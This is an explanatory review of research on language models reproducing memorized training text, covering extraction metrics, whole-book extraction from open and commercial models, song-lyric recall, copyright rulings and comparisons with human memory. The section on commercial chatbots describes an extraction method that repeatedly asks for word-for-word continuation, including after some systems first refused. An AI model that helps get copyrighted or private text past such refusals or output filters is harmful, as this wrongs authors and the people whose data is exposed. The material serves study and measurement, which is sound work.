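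A fairer test allows a few edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one token. Replacing just two tokens of a 50-token suffix gives more than a trillion possible versions, and estimating their combined probability by sampling can take about 100,000 tries per passage. Cooper and colleagues instead use beam search, keeping the 20 most likely partial continuations at each step and dropping the rest. They then add up the probabilities of all the final continuations within five edits of the original. This takes about as much computation as 20 ordinary tries. The total can be too low but not too high, because the search may have dropped some versions that would have counted.

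The researchers applied all four combinations to OLMo 2 32B and passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in its training data:

| | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy try | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

For the same model and passages, the highest rate is more than four times the lowest. For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, allowing five edits raises the rate from 21% to about 32%. Most of the edits that the researchers looked at were changes to spelling or punctuation, which a reader would hardly count as errors. These changes may mean that the model learned from several editions of the novel.

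The extraction rate also depends on the source of the passages. Pythia 12B reached 7.80% on emails from the energy company Enron, by the most generous of these measures, while the similarly sized OLMo 2 13B reached 1.88% on Wikipedia. The Enron collection contains many duplicate messages, and the Pile included it without removing them. A comparison of two models therefore means little unless the tests used the same kind of text and the same measure for both.

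### Whole books in open models

An average over random passages can hide a book that a model has memorized from beginning to end. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models, one book at a time, on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. Llama 3.1 70B (2024) had memorized essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*, even though its average extraction rate for Books3 passages was only about 0.6%.

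They took a 100-token passage from the start of each book, calculated the extraction probability of its second half, moved 10 characters forward and did the same again until they reached the end. *The Great Gatsby* alone gave about 27,000 overlapping passages. They then calculated the book's coverage:

coverage = characters inside at least one suffix with an extraction probability of 0.1% or more ÷ characters in the book

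This measure is generous because each character falls inside about twenty suffixes and only one has to pass, but it is strict because the match must be exact and the prompt is only 50 tokens long.

Coverage was below 2% for most books, even with the Llama models, which memorized more than the others. But Llama 3.1 70B had about 96% coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Its coverage falls to 91% when the minimum probability is raised to 1%, 75% at 10%, and 43% at 50%, so the model could reproduce nearly half of the book, in short pieces, at least half the time.

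Having a book in the training data is not enough for a model to memorize it. Books3 was also part of Pythia 12B's training data, yet the model's coverage of the same Harry Potter novel was only 0.4% with a minimum extraction probability of 1%. For Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, Llama 3.1 70B reached about 49%, while two models of similar size, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, reached about 4% and 6%. A bigger model also doesn't always memorize more of a particular book. Llama 3.1 70B and the much smaller Pythia 12B both had coverage below 0.4% for Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, and Pythia's coverage was higher for passages with at least a 50% chance of being extracted.

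Longer prompts greatly increased coverage for some books. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes, which are about two pages of the novel. For other books, the gains were small and soon levelled off.

Cooper and colleagues checked their method in two ways. They ran the Llama models on four books published in 2025, after training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing came close to passing. In one of the novels, no other suffix had a probability of even one in a quadrillion. They also tested Microsoft's Phi 4 (2024) on books from Books3, though its training data did not include whole copyrighted books. In Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, Phi 4 could complete only four short stretches, including a passage from the King James Bible and a line from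 Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. Coates quotes both, and Phi 4 must have memorized them elsewhere. A few extractable passages are therefore weak evidence that a developer trained on a particular book.

The researchers chose half of the 200 books at random from Books3 and picked the other half themselves, including popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. The 200 books are about 0.1% of the collection, so they are a poor basis for estimating how many books a model has memorized. They do show that the extraction rate for one book can be a hundred times the rate for another.

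Coverage measures recall of separate passages, and the tester needs the book to supply the prefix for each one, so it does not show whether a model can produce a whole book in sequence. To test this, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" and generated the rest with beam search, feeding the model's output back to it as the next prompt. When the model would have stopped at the end of a chapter, the program inserted the next chapter heading, but it supplied no more of the book's prose. The output was a near-exact copy of the 304-page novel. It scored 0.992 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in spacing, capitals and the marking of italics. The result covers one book and one model, and the researchers describe it as an extreme case, unlike most of the other books they tested.

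### Whole books from commercial chatbots

The standard test does not work well on commercial chatbots. Their developers train them for conversation, so they tend to answer a fragment of text instead of completing it, and outsiders usually cannot see the token probabilities. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, therefore gave the system a sentence or so from the beginning of a book and explicitly asked it to continue word for word. If the reply roughly matched the book, they kept asking for more, without supplying any more of the book's text, until the system declined or came to an end, or they reached a fixed number of requests.

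Since the output of such a run can be tens of thousands of words long, with repeats and invented passages mixed in, a test for an exact match would be useless. Ahmed and colleagues instead measured near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall. A program finds every run of words that appears in both the book and the output, in the same order. It joins runs that lie within two words of each other and discards anything shorter than 20 words. Then it joins what remains across gaps of up to 10 words and discards anything shorter than 100 words. Finally,

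nv-recall = words in the remaining blocks ÷ words in the book

Suppose an output contains blocks of 5,000, 800 and 60 matching words from a 100,000-word novel. The 60-word block is too short to count, so the nv-recall is 5.8%. The score would be the same if the output also contained thousands of words that are not in the novel.

Ahmed and colleagues tested four systems between mid-August and mid-September 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied straight away. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

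| System | nv-recall | Longest block |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

GPT-4.1 would not continue past the end of the first chapter, so its 4.0% (still about 3,200 words) reflects when it stopped, not how much of the book its weights hold. The table does not fairly rank the other three systems either, because each figure is the most that the researchers extracted in a single run, and they used different settings for each system. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, changing the settings alone could change the result substantially.

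Extraction rates for the Harry Potter novel were unusually high. The researchers tried thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright in the United States, and most attempts gave an nv-recall of 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was again the main exception, with an nv-recall above 94% on four books: the Harry Potter novel, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the thirteen were chosen because Llama 3.1 70B had already memorized a lot of them, so a book chosen at random would probably have given a lower rate. For *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel by Courtney Milan, extraction failed at the opening request on all four systems. As the researchers expected, it also failed there for a novel published in July 2025, after all four had finished training.

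A low percentage of a book can still be a lot of text. Grok 3 produced 1.3% of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, which was about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1 scored zero on the same book, although it wrote a fluent scene with Martin's characters and much of the prologue's plot. Llama similarly kept some of the gist of *Sandman Slim* but invented the words.

The scores are lower bounds, because the program excludes short blocks and out-of-order text, and a different approach might have extracted more. They may also soon be out of date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat application by the end of November 2025, and results for one version of a system are a poor guide to the next.

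### Song lyrics

In *Beyond English*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for the lyrics of popular songs in English, French, Chinese and Korean. They gave only the title and the singer, much as people who want lyrics from a chatbot usually just name the song, and they made each request in all four languages. The students who recalled Beatles songs had more help, since they got the first line too.

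Chen and colleagues scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of a reference text appears in the output in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference is "Twinkle, twinkle, little star, how I wonder what you are" and a model writes "Twinkle, twinkle, little star, now I see just what you are", eight of the ten reference words appear in the right order, so the score in its simplest form is 0.8. This answer would fail the standard extraction test.

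They also counted refusals and, for three of the models, used GPT-4o to judge how much of the lyrics was invented. The results below are for English and Korean songs. The scores and refusals come from requests in English.

| Model | Refused, English songs | ROUGE-L, English songs | Invented, English songs | ROUGE-L, Korean songs | Invented, Korean songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 (2024) | 16% | 0.56 | 23% | 0.25 | 86% |
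| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 0% | 0.51 | 27% | 0.24 | 79% |
| Mixtral 8x7B (2023) | 0% | 0.28 | not given | 0.20 | not given |
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 2% | 0.23 | not given | 0.23 | not given |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) | 100% | 0.11 | not given | 0.09 | not given |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94% | 0.08 | 22% | 0.07 | 97% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 100% | 0.06 | not given | 0.07 | not given |

The scores make sense only alongside the columns on invented lyrics. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused every one of these requests and still scored between 0.06 and 0.11, because even a refusal shares a few common words with a song. Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3 70B scored about 0.25 on Korean songs, though roughly four-fifths or more of what they wrote was made up. A model can therefore score 0.25 with hardly any memorization, at least on songs that repeat many common words.

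The scores of 0.56 and 0.51 for English songs are well above that level and must owe a good deal to memorized lyrics. But they don't mean that the models knew 56% or 51% of the words. Each score is an average over many songs, and for Gemini 2.0 it includes the refusals. Its best English answer scored 0.96, which is nearly the complete song, so its average could combine some songs that it reproduced almost perfectly with others that it largely made up. The scores also aren't directly comparable to the 21% of lines that the Beatles students recalled, because they measure average overlap with the whole song rather than the share of lines recalled.

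The language of the song made a large difference to how much of the lyrics a model reproduced, but the language of the request hardly mattered. Llama 3 70B scored 0.51 on English songs, 0.16 on French ones and 0.11 on Chinese ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models had seen much more English text in training, which fits the pattern of repeated text in the other tests. When asked in English, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 94% of requests for English songs but only 20% of requests for Chinese songs.

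The study covers popular songs, which are all over the web, and doesn't count translations or close imitations of a lyric. It used only one kind of prompt, which included none of the lyrics. For the models that refused, the low scores therefore suggest what a fan would have received from a simple request, but they don't show how many of the songs GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku had memorized.

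## What it means to call regurgitation a defect

Extraction rates measure how much text a model will reproduce, but not whether reproducing it is a fault. People who call regurgitation a defect may mean that the developer did not intend it, that the model stored the wording of its training texts when it should have learned something more general, that the output harms someone, or that no ordinary person could recall text that way. Because "defect" can mean any of these, people can easily argue for one and conclude another.

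Five examples help distinguish them. Suppose a chatbot with web search switched off answers each of these requests by reproducing text word for word from its weights. A student asks for the Gettysburg Address. A programmer asks for a standard software licence to include with a project. A reader asks for the text of an old poem by its title, and the poem is long out of copyright. A fan asks for the full lyrics of a song that is still in copyright. Someone designing a form asks for a made-up phone number and gets the number of a real private person.

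| Exact output | Unintended by the developer? | A sign of bad learning? | Harmful? | Beyond what people do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gettysburg Address | Probably not | No | No | No |
| Software licence | Probably not | No | No | Yes |
| Old poem | Probably not | No | No | Depends on the poem |
| Lyric in copyright | Yes, by most accounts | No | Yes, without a licence | Not for one song |
| Private phone number | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

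Judging by intention and judging by harm give the same answers, probably because companies disown the outputs most likely to get them sued. Comparing models with people gives very different answers, because hardly anyone knows a software licence by heart but plenty of people know a few phone numbers. By this standard, reciting the licence is a defect, even though the programmer needs its exact words. Reciting the phone number is acceptable, though it may do the most damage of the five.

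### What the developer intended

In January 2024, soon after the *New York Times* sued it, OpenAI (2024) described regurgitation as "a rare bug that we are working to drive to zero". It called memorization "a rare failure of the learning process" because it had designed its models to learn concepts and apply them to new problems. It also said it had measures to limit memorization and to keep memorized text out of its models' answers.

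A bug is a departure from a specification, so whether regurgitation is a bug depends on the specification. It is a failure of the product OpenAI wanted, which would learn concepts, but a success by the only standard used in training, which is how well the model predicts its training texts. A model that is nearly certain of every word of a lyric does very well by that standard. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) makes a similar point. Developers may hope that a model learns abstract patterns, but nothing in the process seems to limit it to them.

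Other developers gave the Copyright Office similar accounts. Google said that a model contains no copy of its training data. OpenAI and others accepted that models memorize some text, but called this "a bug, not a feature". Meta cited an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that about 1% of training data is memorized. The Office replied that even 1% may be a lot when the data include more than 200 million documents. OpenAI still described repetition as unintended in the Munich lyrics case, decided in November 2025.

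In American courts, developers have relied mainly on what reaches users. In *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on claims against Meta by Richard Kadrey and twelve other authors. He found that Meta had given its Llama models extra training to stop them from outputting certain texts, and that this seemed to have worked. Meta's expert used prompts designed to bring out memorized text and never got more than 50 tokens from any of the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert, using the Llama model most prone to regurgitation, got 50 tokens in 60% of tests. Chhabria concluded that nobody could use Llama to read the plaintiffs' books. That fits what Cooper and colleagues found for Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, but it would not hold for the Harry Potter novel, which Llama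 3.1 70B reproduced almost in full.

Anthropic used software to check what goes into and comes out of its chatbot, Claude. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge Alsup accepted that these filters had kept infringing text from users, and the authors suing Anthropic did not claim otherwise. He also quoted an exhibit according to which the company's models memorize "A LOT, like A LOT". Music publishers went further in a separate case against Anthropic. Their lawyers wrote that the company had tried to make its models memorize lyrics so that the models would output them, according to *On Memorization*, an essay from Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that represents authors. If the publishers can prove this, a model that prints a lyric is working as intended and by that standard has no defect, even though the songwriter is no better off.

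The same essay describes asking Gemini and ChatGPT for the *Mona Lisa*. Both produced a recognizable copy, which the essay says the companies allow because the painting is out of copyright. They presumably allow the Gettysburg Address for the same reason. The training procedure stores the Address and the lyric in the same way, so "bug" in this sense means an output that a company doesn't currently want. A new licensing deal could make a song's lyrics acceptable without changing the model.

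### Whether memorizing is learning badly

A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on data it has not seen. Larger language models memorize more, but they also tend to predict unseen text better, so regurgitation is not a reliable sign of overfitting. For example, Llama 3.1 70B has memorized essentially all of *1984*, and people still use it to edit emails and translate documents.

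In 2020 the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued mathematically that good learning sometimes requires memorization. His argument gives a reason to doubt a narrower complaint about regurgitation, that memorizing the wording is wasteful because a model needs only the facts and the general patterns of language. Suppose a program learns to name birds from photographs, and its training set has just one photograph of some rare species. The program cannot tell whether the photograph is mislabelled or is the only example of a species it will meet again. If it ignores the photograph and the species does turn up, it will get the name wrong. One rare species hardly matters, but the errors add up if a large share of all birds belong to rare species. The best strategy is then to memorize the label of every odd example, including some that are mislabelled.

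Feldman's proof is about programs that sort things into categories and memorize labels. Researchers working on image generators, whom the U.S. Copyright Office quotes, suggested that the theory might extend to generative models, but did not show that it does. They also asked whether newer models perform better because they memorize more. For text, the argument is a good reason for a model to memorize a fact that appeared only once in training, such as where a minor poet was born, but a much weaker reason to memorize the paragraph that mentioned it.

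*FictionalQA* tested whether models can learn facts without memorizing the wording. It used GPT-4o to invent events and write them up as news stories, blog posts, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries and corporate documents. It then continued training several Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text, and asked them multiple-choice questions about the events. The models answered more questions correctly after reading the documents, and the larger ones improved more. These gains appeared early in training, before even the strongest models had memorized the endings of all the documents.

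The researchers also trained models on structured fact sheets, which listed the people, places and other details of each event. The models soon memorized these sheets but improved least on the questions. Apparently a model can memorize a document without being able to do much with its facts, and can also benefit from a document it hasn't memorized.

There are two reasons for caution. There were far fewer fact sheets than documents, so the models saw each sheet more often, and the experiment could not separate the effect of repetition from the effect of varied wording. The models also improved almost as much on questions about events that the researchers had left out of training, so part of the improvement must have come from learning what these invented stories were generally like. The researchers could not say how much.

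The experiment makes it hard to argue that a model has to store documents to learn from them, but developers may still be unable to prevent storage easily without losing some of the learning. Matthew Sag, a law professor quoted in the Authors Alliance essay, argues that most serious attempts to stop models retaining protected wording would also "blunt" their capacity to learn useful things. He could be right about the methods developers have even if facts and wording are separable in principle. The essay goes further and argues that people should welcome memorization, because users can do more with a model that retains more varied material.

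Some knowledge also consists of exact words. Linguists know the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which Noam Chomsky wrote to show that a sentence can be grammatical and still make no sense. When researchers gave Llama 3 the word "Colorless", it gave "green" a probability of 20% and every later word more than 90%. A linguistics student who could only paraphrase the sentence would not know it. The same is true of the Gettysburg Address, the poem, the lyric and the licence, and in all four cases the user wanted the exact words.

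The phone number is different because the user wanted a new one. A model that answers with a real number has recalled something when it should have made something up. A novelist would have the same problem if an invented couple, Mr. and Mrs. D, kept turning into the Dursleys. It makes sense to say that such a model has learned badly, because a memory has displaced the general ability the user was relying on. But the fault shows only when the model is meant to produce something new. If the user had asked for the number of a well-known restaurant, the same kind of memory would have given the right answer.

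### Who is harmed

A court asks about harm more directly. Chhabria reasoned that if Llama could generate significant portions of the authors' books, people would read its output instead, which would hurt the market for the books. He found that 50 tokens were far too few to have that effect. For comparison, he cited the litigation over Google Books, a search service that shows short snippets of scanned books. The appeals court in that case had allowed snippets that could add up to 16% of a book, partly because they were scattered through the text, but warned that a continuous block of that size would be a different matter. In Bartz v. Anthropic, also brought by authors, Alsup similarly said that the authors would have "a different case" if infringing text had reached users.

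The share of a work that a model reproduces is a reasonable guide to the harm for a novel but a poor one for short texts. A lyric may have only two or three hundred words, so a single reply can reproduce all of it. The Authors Alliance essay argues that a regurgitated passage does not compete with the book it came from, which is plausible for a page of a novel but not for a complete lyric. A phone number has about ten digits, too few to fill the 50-token suffix of the standard extraction test, and the harm to its owner does not depend on the share of a work reproduced.

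Whether an output is harmful also depends on facts outside the model. If the company behind the chatbot buys a licence for the song, the same weights can produce the same words without wronging anybody. A refusal or a small mistake can also do harm. For example, a programmer may be worse off if the model leaves a clause out of a licence and they publish their code under that version.

Harm is therefore a good reason to control what a system outputs, but a less direct reason to object to what the model has memorized. It becomes a reason to object to the memorization itself when nobody can reliably control the output. The Copyright Office points out that users can get around filters, sometimes unintentionally. A developer that publishes a model's weights also can't control what software other people use with them. In either case, a private number stored in the weights is a risk even if nobody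 has yet asked for it.

### The argument from human learning

The comparison with people is more often a defence of language models than a complaint about them. Put in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. People may read a text, remember it and draw on it when they write, without paying the author each time.
2. A language model does the same thing.
3. If a person and a model do the same thing, we should judge them alike.
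4. Training a model, and the memory that training leaves behind, is therefore no more of a fault than reading and remembering.

In Bartz, the authors raised the comparison first, arguing that training a model on books was like using books to teach a person to read and write, and that they should therefore be able to stop Anthropic from doing it. Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. He reasoned that authors have no right to stop people from learning from their books, and that people have always "admired, memorized, and internalized" what they read. He asked whether someone who memorized all the modern classics and then wrote in a blend of their styles would break copyright law, and answered, "Of course not". When the authors objected that models would produce a flood of competing books, Alsup replied that they might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren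 to write well.

Alsup's imaginary reader memorizes the classics and then writes something new instead of reciting them, and Alsup relied on the fact that no infringing text had reached Claude's users. The ruling therefore defends a model's memorizing a text, but not its regurgitating that text. Alsup also noted that readers may have to pay to get a book, and he did not excuse Anthropic for building its library from pirated copies.

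Two days later, Chhabria called the schoolchildren comparison "inapt". He said that teaching children to write is not remotely like building a product that lets one person produce countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time. This objection is about the effect on the market for books, so a person could accept it and still believe that models learn much as people do.

He took up that belief elsewhere in the ruling, in reply to a group of law professors who supported the authors. The professors also compared training to human reading, but they used the comparison against Meta. If a model reads a book as a person does, they argued, then Meta was using the books for their ordinary purpose. That makes it harder to defend the copying as fair use, the rule in American law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Chhabria disagreed. Predicting missing words billions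 or trillions of times, he wrote, "is not how a human reads a book." He added that Meta had used the books to build a tool for everyone, rather than giving them to one student. These differences between models and people helped Meta because they made its use of the books look new. But he also worried about the market because so many people can use the tool.

Chhabria's description of reading is a little too simple. People also predict the next word as they read, and they read predictable words faster, as Oh and Linzen explain in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2026). Large models predict the next word much better than people do, partly because they remember their training texts more faithfully.

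In its 2025 report, the Copyright Office rejects the argument. It says the law does not let people do anything they want in order to learn. A student, for example, may not copy every book in the library for her own education, and has to buy or borrow them. The Office also contrasts people's imperfect impressions of what they read with a trained model's ability to create at superhuman speed and scale. The report does not bind courts, but they may find it persuasive, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training*.

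The remark about imperfect impressions is true of most of what people read, but not of the texts they know best, as John Basinger's recitation of *Paradise Lost* shows. Models also keep little of the wording of most books. Imperfect memory therefore separates the typical person from the models that memorize most, but not all people from all models.

The Office makes a better argument when it quotes the law professor Robert Brauneis, who says that training a model "transcends the human limitations that underlie the structure of the exclusive rights". Copyright law has never needed a rule about remembering, because people forget most of what they read and can recite the rest only slowly, to whoever is within earshot. If that is why the law doesn't restrict memory, the permission in the first step of the argument depends on these human limits and may not extend to a system without them.

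### Whether a human standard can bind a machine

Even if models and people remembered in the same way, we would still need a reason to judge them alike. We leave people's memories alone for reasons that have little to do with copyright. A person cannot forget a book on a judge's orders, and policing what people remember would intrude on their thoughts. Neither reason obviously applies to a model. Its developer can choose the training data, filter the output, or train a new version, so a rule that is right for people could be too lenient for models.

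The comparison with people doesn't show that something is wrong either. A calculator isn't defective because it does sums that people can't. Oh and Linzen say that superhuman prediction is "benign and even desirable" in many uses of AI, and object to it only when language models are used to study how people read. Psychologists in their field use the models' probabilities to estimate how surprising each word of a text will be to a reader, because a surprising word should take longer to read. Up to a point, better models gave better estimates of reading times, but in studies published since about 2022, more powerful models have given worse ones.

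Oh and Linzen attribute this to what the models have learned and memorized. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model gives "Tupelo" a high probability, while many readers don't know the city. Oh and Linzen expect an even bigger gap for famous documents such as the Declaration of Independence, which models have probably memorized and most people have not. The evidence for their explanation is still mostly correlational, and they call for experiments that measure what readers know. One remedy they suggest is to make models unlearn things that most readers don't know.

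A model that knows the Declaration by heart is a poor instrument for a psychologist who wants a stand-in for an ordinary reader, but it is useful to a student who needs the text. Comparison with human memory is appropriate in the psychologist's case because the psychologist chose that standard. Someone who criticizes a chatbot by the same standard has to explain why a chatbot should remember as people do. The explanation will usually be about harm, for example that songwriters lose money when a machine can recite their songs to anyone.

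### The perfect reciter

Suppose a woman has read a million borrowed books, each of them once, and can recite any of them without a mistake. Her memory is further from the ordinary than that of any language model whose recall researchers have measured. Has anything gone wrong with it?

Alsup considered something close to this in his ruling. He assumed for the sake of argument, as the authors claimed, that Anthropic's models had memorized the books they trained on almost word for word and could have recited them if asked. He still held that the training was lawful, in part because filters stopped any recitation from reaching the public. This assumption favored the authors, since tests on open models extracted only fragments of most books.

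Most people would probably agree with him about the woman. If she recites a poem to a friend who asks for it, nobody objects. If she sets up a telephone service and recites new novels to paying callers, the publishers could ask a court to close the service, but it would be odd to ask the court to make her forget the novels. If she gives a stranger somebody's private number, we blame her for sharing it rather than for knowing it, since many people might have known the number and kept it to themselves.

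Her memory itself looks faulty only in cryptomnesia, when she mistakes remembering for inventing. For example, she might write a short story that she sincerely believes is her own, but that is actually a chapter from one of the million books. Similarly, a model might give out a real phone number when the user wanted an invented one. In both cases, an exact memory appears where something invented was wanted, and a less exact memory might have done no harm.

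The comparison favors models in some ways. The woman is one person, who gets tired and can refuse a caller she doesn't trust. A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and if it publishes the weights, anyone can question a private copy for as long as they like. Nobody designed her memory, but a developer decides what goes into a model's training data, often knows that repeated passages are likely to be memorized, and can be asked why it did not take the phone numbers out.

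We may also tolerate the woman partly because she is rare. The law could ignore a single perfect reciter, as it ignores actors who know their parts. If everyone had a perfect reciter on their phone, publishers would soon want rules about what it may recite, and many people would want to know whether it had read anything about them.

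## Fidelity: how exact the two kinds of recall are

Critics who call a model's recall too exact usually rely on the contrast that the US Copyright Office drew between people's imperfect impressions and perfect copies. Spelled out, the argument has three steps:

1. People keep only imperfect impressions of the wording of what they read.
2. Language models keep copies of it.
3. A model's recall is therefore faulty, because it is more exact than recall should be.

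JB is an exception to the first step, and the many books that models barely retain are exceptions to the second. Psychologists and computer scientists score recall so differently that it is hard to tell how much these exceptions matter.

### JB on the models' test

JB got 88% of the words right when Seamon and colleagues read him two lines and asked for the next ten. Researchers who test models usually ask for something stricter, the next 50 tokens (about 38 English words) without a single mistake. To estimate how JB would do on that test, suppose that he had an 88% chance of getting each word right, whatever happened on the words around it. His chance of getting 38 in a row would be

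0.88³⁸ ≈ 0.008

or less than 1%. At 98%, roughly his accuracy in a performance he had rehearsed for, the chance would be 0.98³⁸, or about 46%. Ten more correct words in every hundred make an exact passage about sixty times as likely. On the unrehearsed figure, a man who has recited the whole epic from memory would do about as well as OLMo 2 32B did on Wikipedia, and that model had memorized very little of Wikipedia.

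JB's mistakes were unevenly spread, however. He got every word right in the openings of Books V, VI and VII, and made about one slip in each of five other passages. In the middle of Book VII, he got only 42% of the words right. The average chance of 38 exact words, calculated separately for each of the 24 passages, is about 33%, some forty times the original estimate. The same method gives about 57% for the rehearsed performance, where four of the nine passages the researchers could check were perfect.

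These estimates are rough. Mistakes probably cluster within a passage, since forgetting a line loses eight or nine words at once but leaves the other lines intact, and this would raise the figures. On the other hand, the researchers gave JB extra words on 13 of the 24 laboratory trials, while a model gets none after its prefix.

Scoring a model by JB's rule changes its result just as much. Pythia 12B failed the exact test on the passage described earlier because it got the 37th token wrong, but it would score at least 72% if it got credit for each correct token. A person who drops a line and carries on scores badly on an exact match but well on a count of correct words, whereas a model that makes one wrong choice often does badly on both from then on, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

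By the exact-match rule, JB recalled one passage in three, a far higher rate than models reach on ordinary training text. Llama 3.1 70B probably had a higher rate on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, where it had at least an even chance of reproducing any given 50-token piece from 43% of the book. Both results are unusual, since few people spend thousands of hours on one poem and models memorize few books as heavily as that novel.

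### Two measurements of song lyrics

Researchers have asked both students and models for the words of famous songs, but the two studies differed in nearly everything that affects the result. The students in *Memorabeatlia* recalled 21% of the lines. When Chen and colleagues asked models for English songs, Gemini 2.0 had an average ROUGE-L score of 0.56 and Llama 3 70B had 0.51. Because of the differences between the studies, these results don't show that the models remembered more than twice as much as the students.

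| | Students | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | Title and first line | Title and singer |
| What the score counts | Share of lines recalled | Overlap in word order, with a penalty for extra words |
| Songs | Beatles songs | 50 songs from 1930 to 2012, picked from the charts of music services |
| Refusals | None reported | 16% of requests to Gemini 2.0, none to Llama 3 70B |

The scoring difference can be partly removed. Chen and colleagues used a version of ROUGE-L that combines two shares, the share of the song that appears in the answer and the share of the answer that belongs to the song:

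score = 2 × (share of song in answer × share of answer in song) ÷ (share of song in answer + share of answer in song)

A student who wrote down 21% of a song perfectly and added nothing else would score 2 × 0.21 × 1 ÷ 1.21, or about 0.35, which is much closer to the models' scores than 21% looks. This estimate is approximate because lines vary in length and an average over songs would differ slightly.

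Refusals, on the other hand, lowered the models' average scores. If Gemini's refusals scored about 0.06, as GPT-4o's did, its answers for the other songs must have averaged about 0.65. The choice of songs probably favoured the models too, because the words of chart hits are all over the web, while the students could rely only on what they had happened to hear. Nobody has tested people and models on the same songs with the same cue.

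Chen and colleagues also measured the longest unbroken run of correct tokens in each answer, which is closer to what critics mean by a copy. For English songs in 2024, this run averaged about 27 tokens with Gemini 2.0 and 26 with Llama 3 70B, or roughly twenty words, which is a couple of lines. The best answers contained runs of 85 and 76 tokens, respectively.

### The same text for people and a model

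Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, had people and a model predict the next word in the same text. They took five passages from transcripts of spoken stories, most of them 50 to 65 words long, and presented each one two, three or four times in a row. The 100 participants, recruited online, saw each word alone for 0.4 seconds. About every thirteen words, the display paused and showed the last ten words, and participants had ten seconds to type the next one. GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, received the same running text.

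On the first showing of a passage, how hard each word was for the model correlated at 0.87 with how hard it was for the participants. The correlation fell to 0.24 on the second showing and 0.05 on the third. People improved a little each time, while the model was almost perfect after a single showing. This explains part of the drop, since a model that gets nearly every word right has hardly any variation in its performance to correlate with people's.

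The researchers traced the model's accuracy to its attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words influence the next prediction. Some of these heads find the previous occurrence of the current word and raise the probability of the word that followed it. When a text repeats, that word is the correct prediction, so the model can copy it from the earlier passage.

The model could do this because the first showing was still in its prompt. The participants had only ten words in front of them and had to remember the rest. The experiment therefore measures how well a model copies from its prompt, much like the digit test mentioned earlier, and doesn't show whether models keep copies of their training texts.

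Vaidya and colleagues made a small language model's attention heads give more weight to recent words, so that the influence of older ones faded roughly as human memory does. The model's accuracy on repeated passages moved closer to people's, but it became worse at predicting ordinary stories that did not repeat. Its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by more than 40% when they changed the layer where copying was strongest, and by about 15% in the layer they thought best to change. In this model, at least, exact copying helped with predicting language.

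### What people and models get wrong

When people who know a text well make mistakes in recalling it, they mostly leave parts out and get little of the rest wrong. This was true of the Beatles students, Rubin's students and JB. Outside his two worst passages, JB left out only 1.73 words per ten lines.

Models leave things out as well, but they also make things up. By GPT-4o's count, about a quarter of the lines that Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3 70B gave for English songs were invented. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a model asked for "Imagine" got four lines right and two wrong, including an opening line with "hell" where John Lennon sang "heaven". Another model, asked for the French song "Douce France", gave the chorus without a wrong word but left out the verses, as a student might. A third, asked for a Korean lyric, repeated two invented lines over and over.

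That share is probably too high, because GPT-4o counted a line with one wrong word as wholly invented. Its judgements also had a correlation of only 0.85 with people's on a sample of 100 answers. Even so, fluent wrong lines seem much more common in the models' answers than in the students'.

Language models fill gaps in recall partly because the decoding procedure keeps adding tokens until the model gives a high probability to stopping. After a wrong line, the model continues from that line. JB could tell when he had gone blank, and in performance he would look at the poem. But people are less careful with texts they have only just learned. In one experiment, 27 students heard a railway ballad, *The Wreck of the Old 97*, ten times and tried to write it out ten minutes later. At the phrase "saying Steve", nine got the words right, three left them out, and fifteen wrote something else. People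 may therefore leave gaps instead of filling them mainly in old, well-practised texts.

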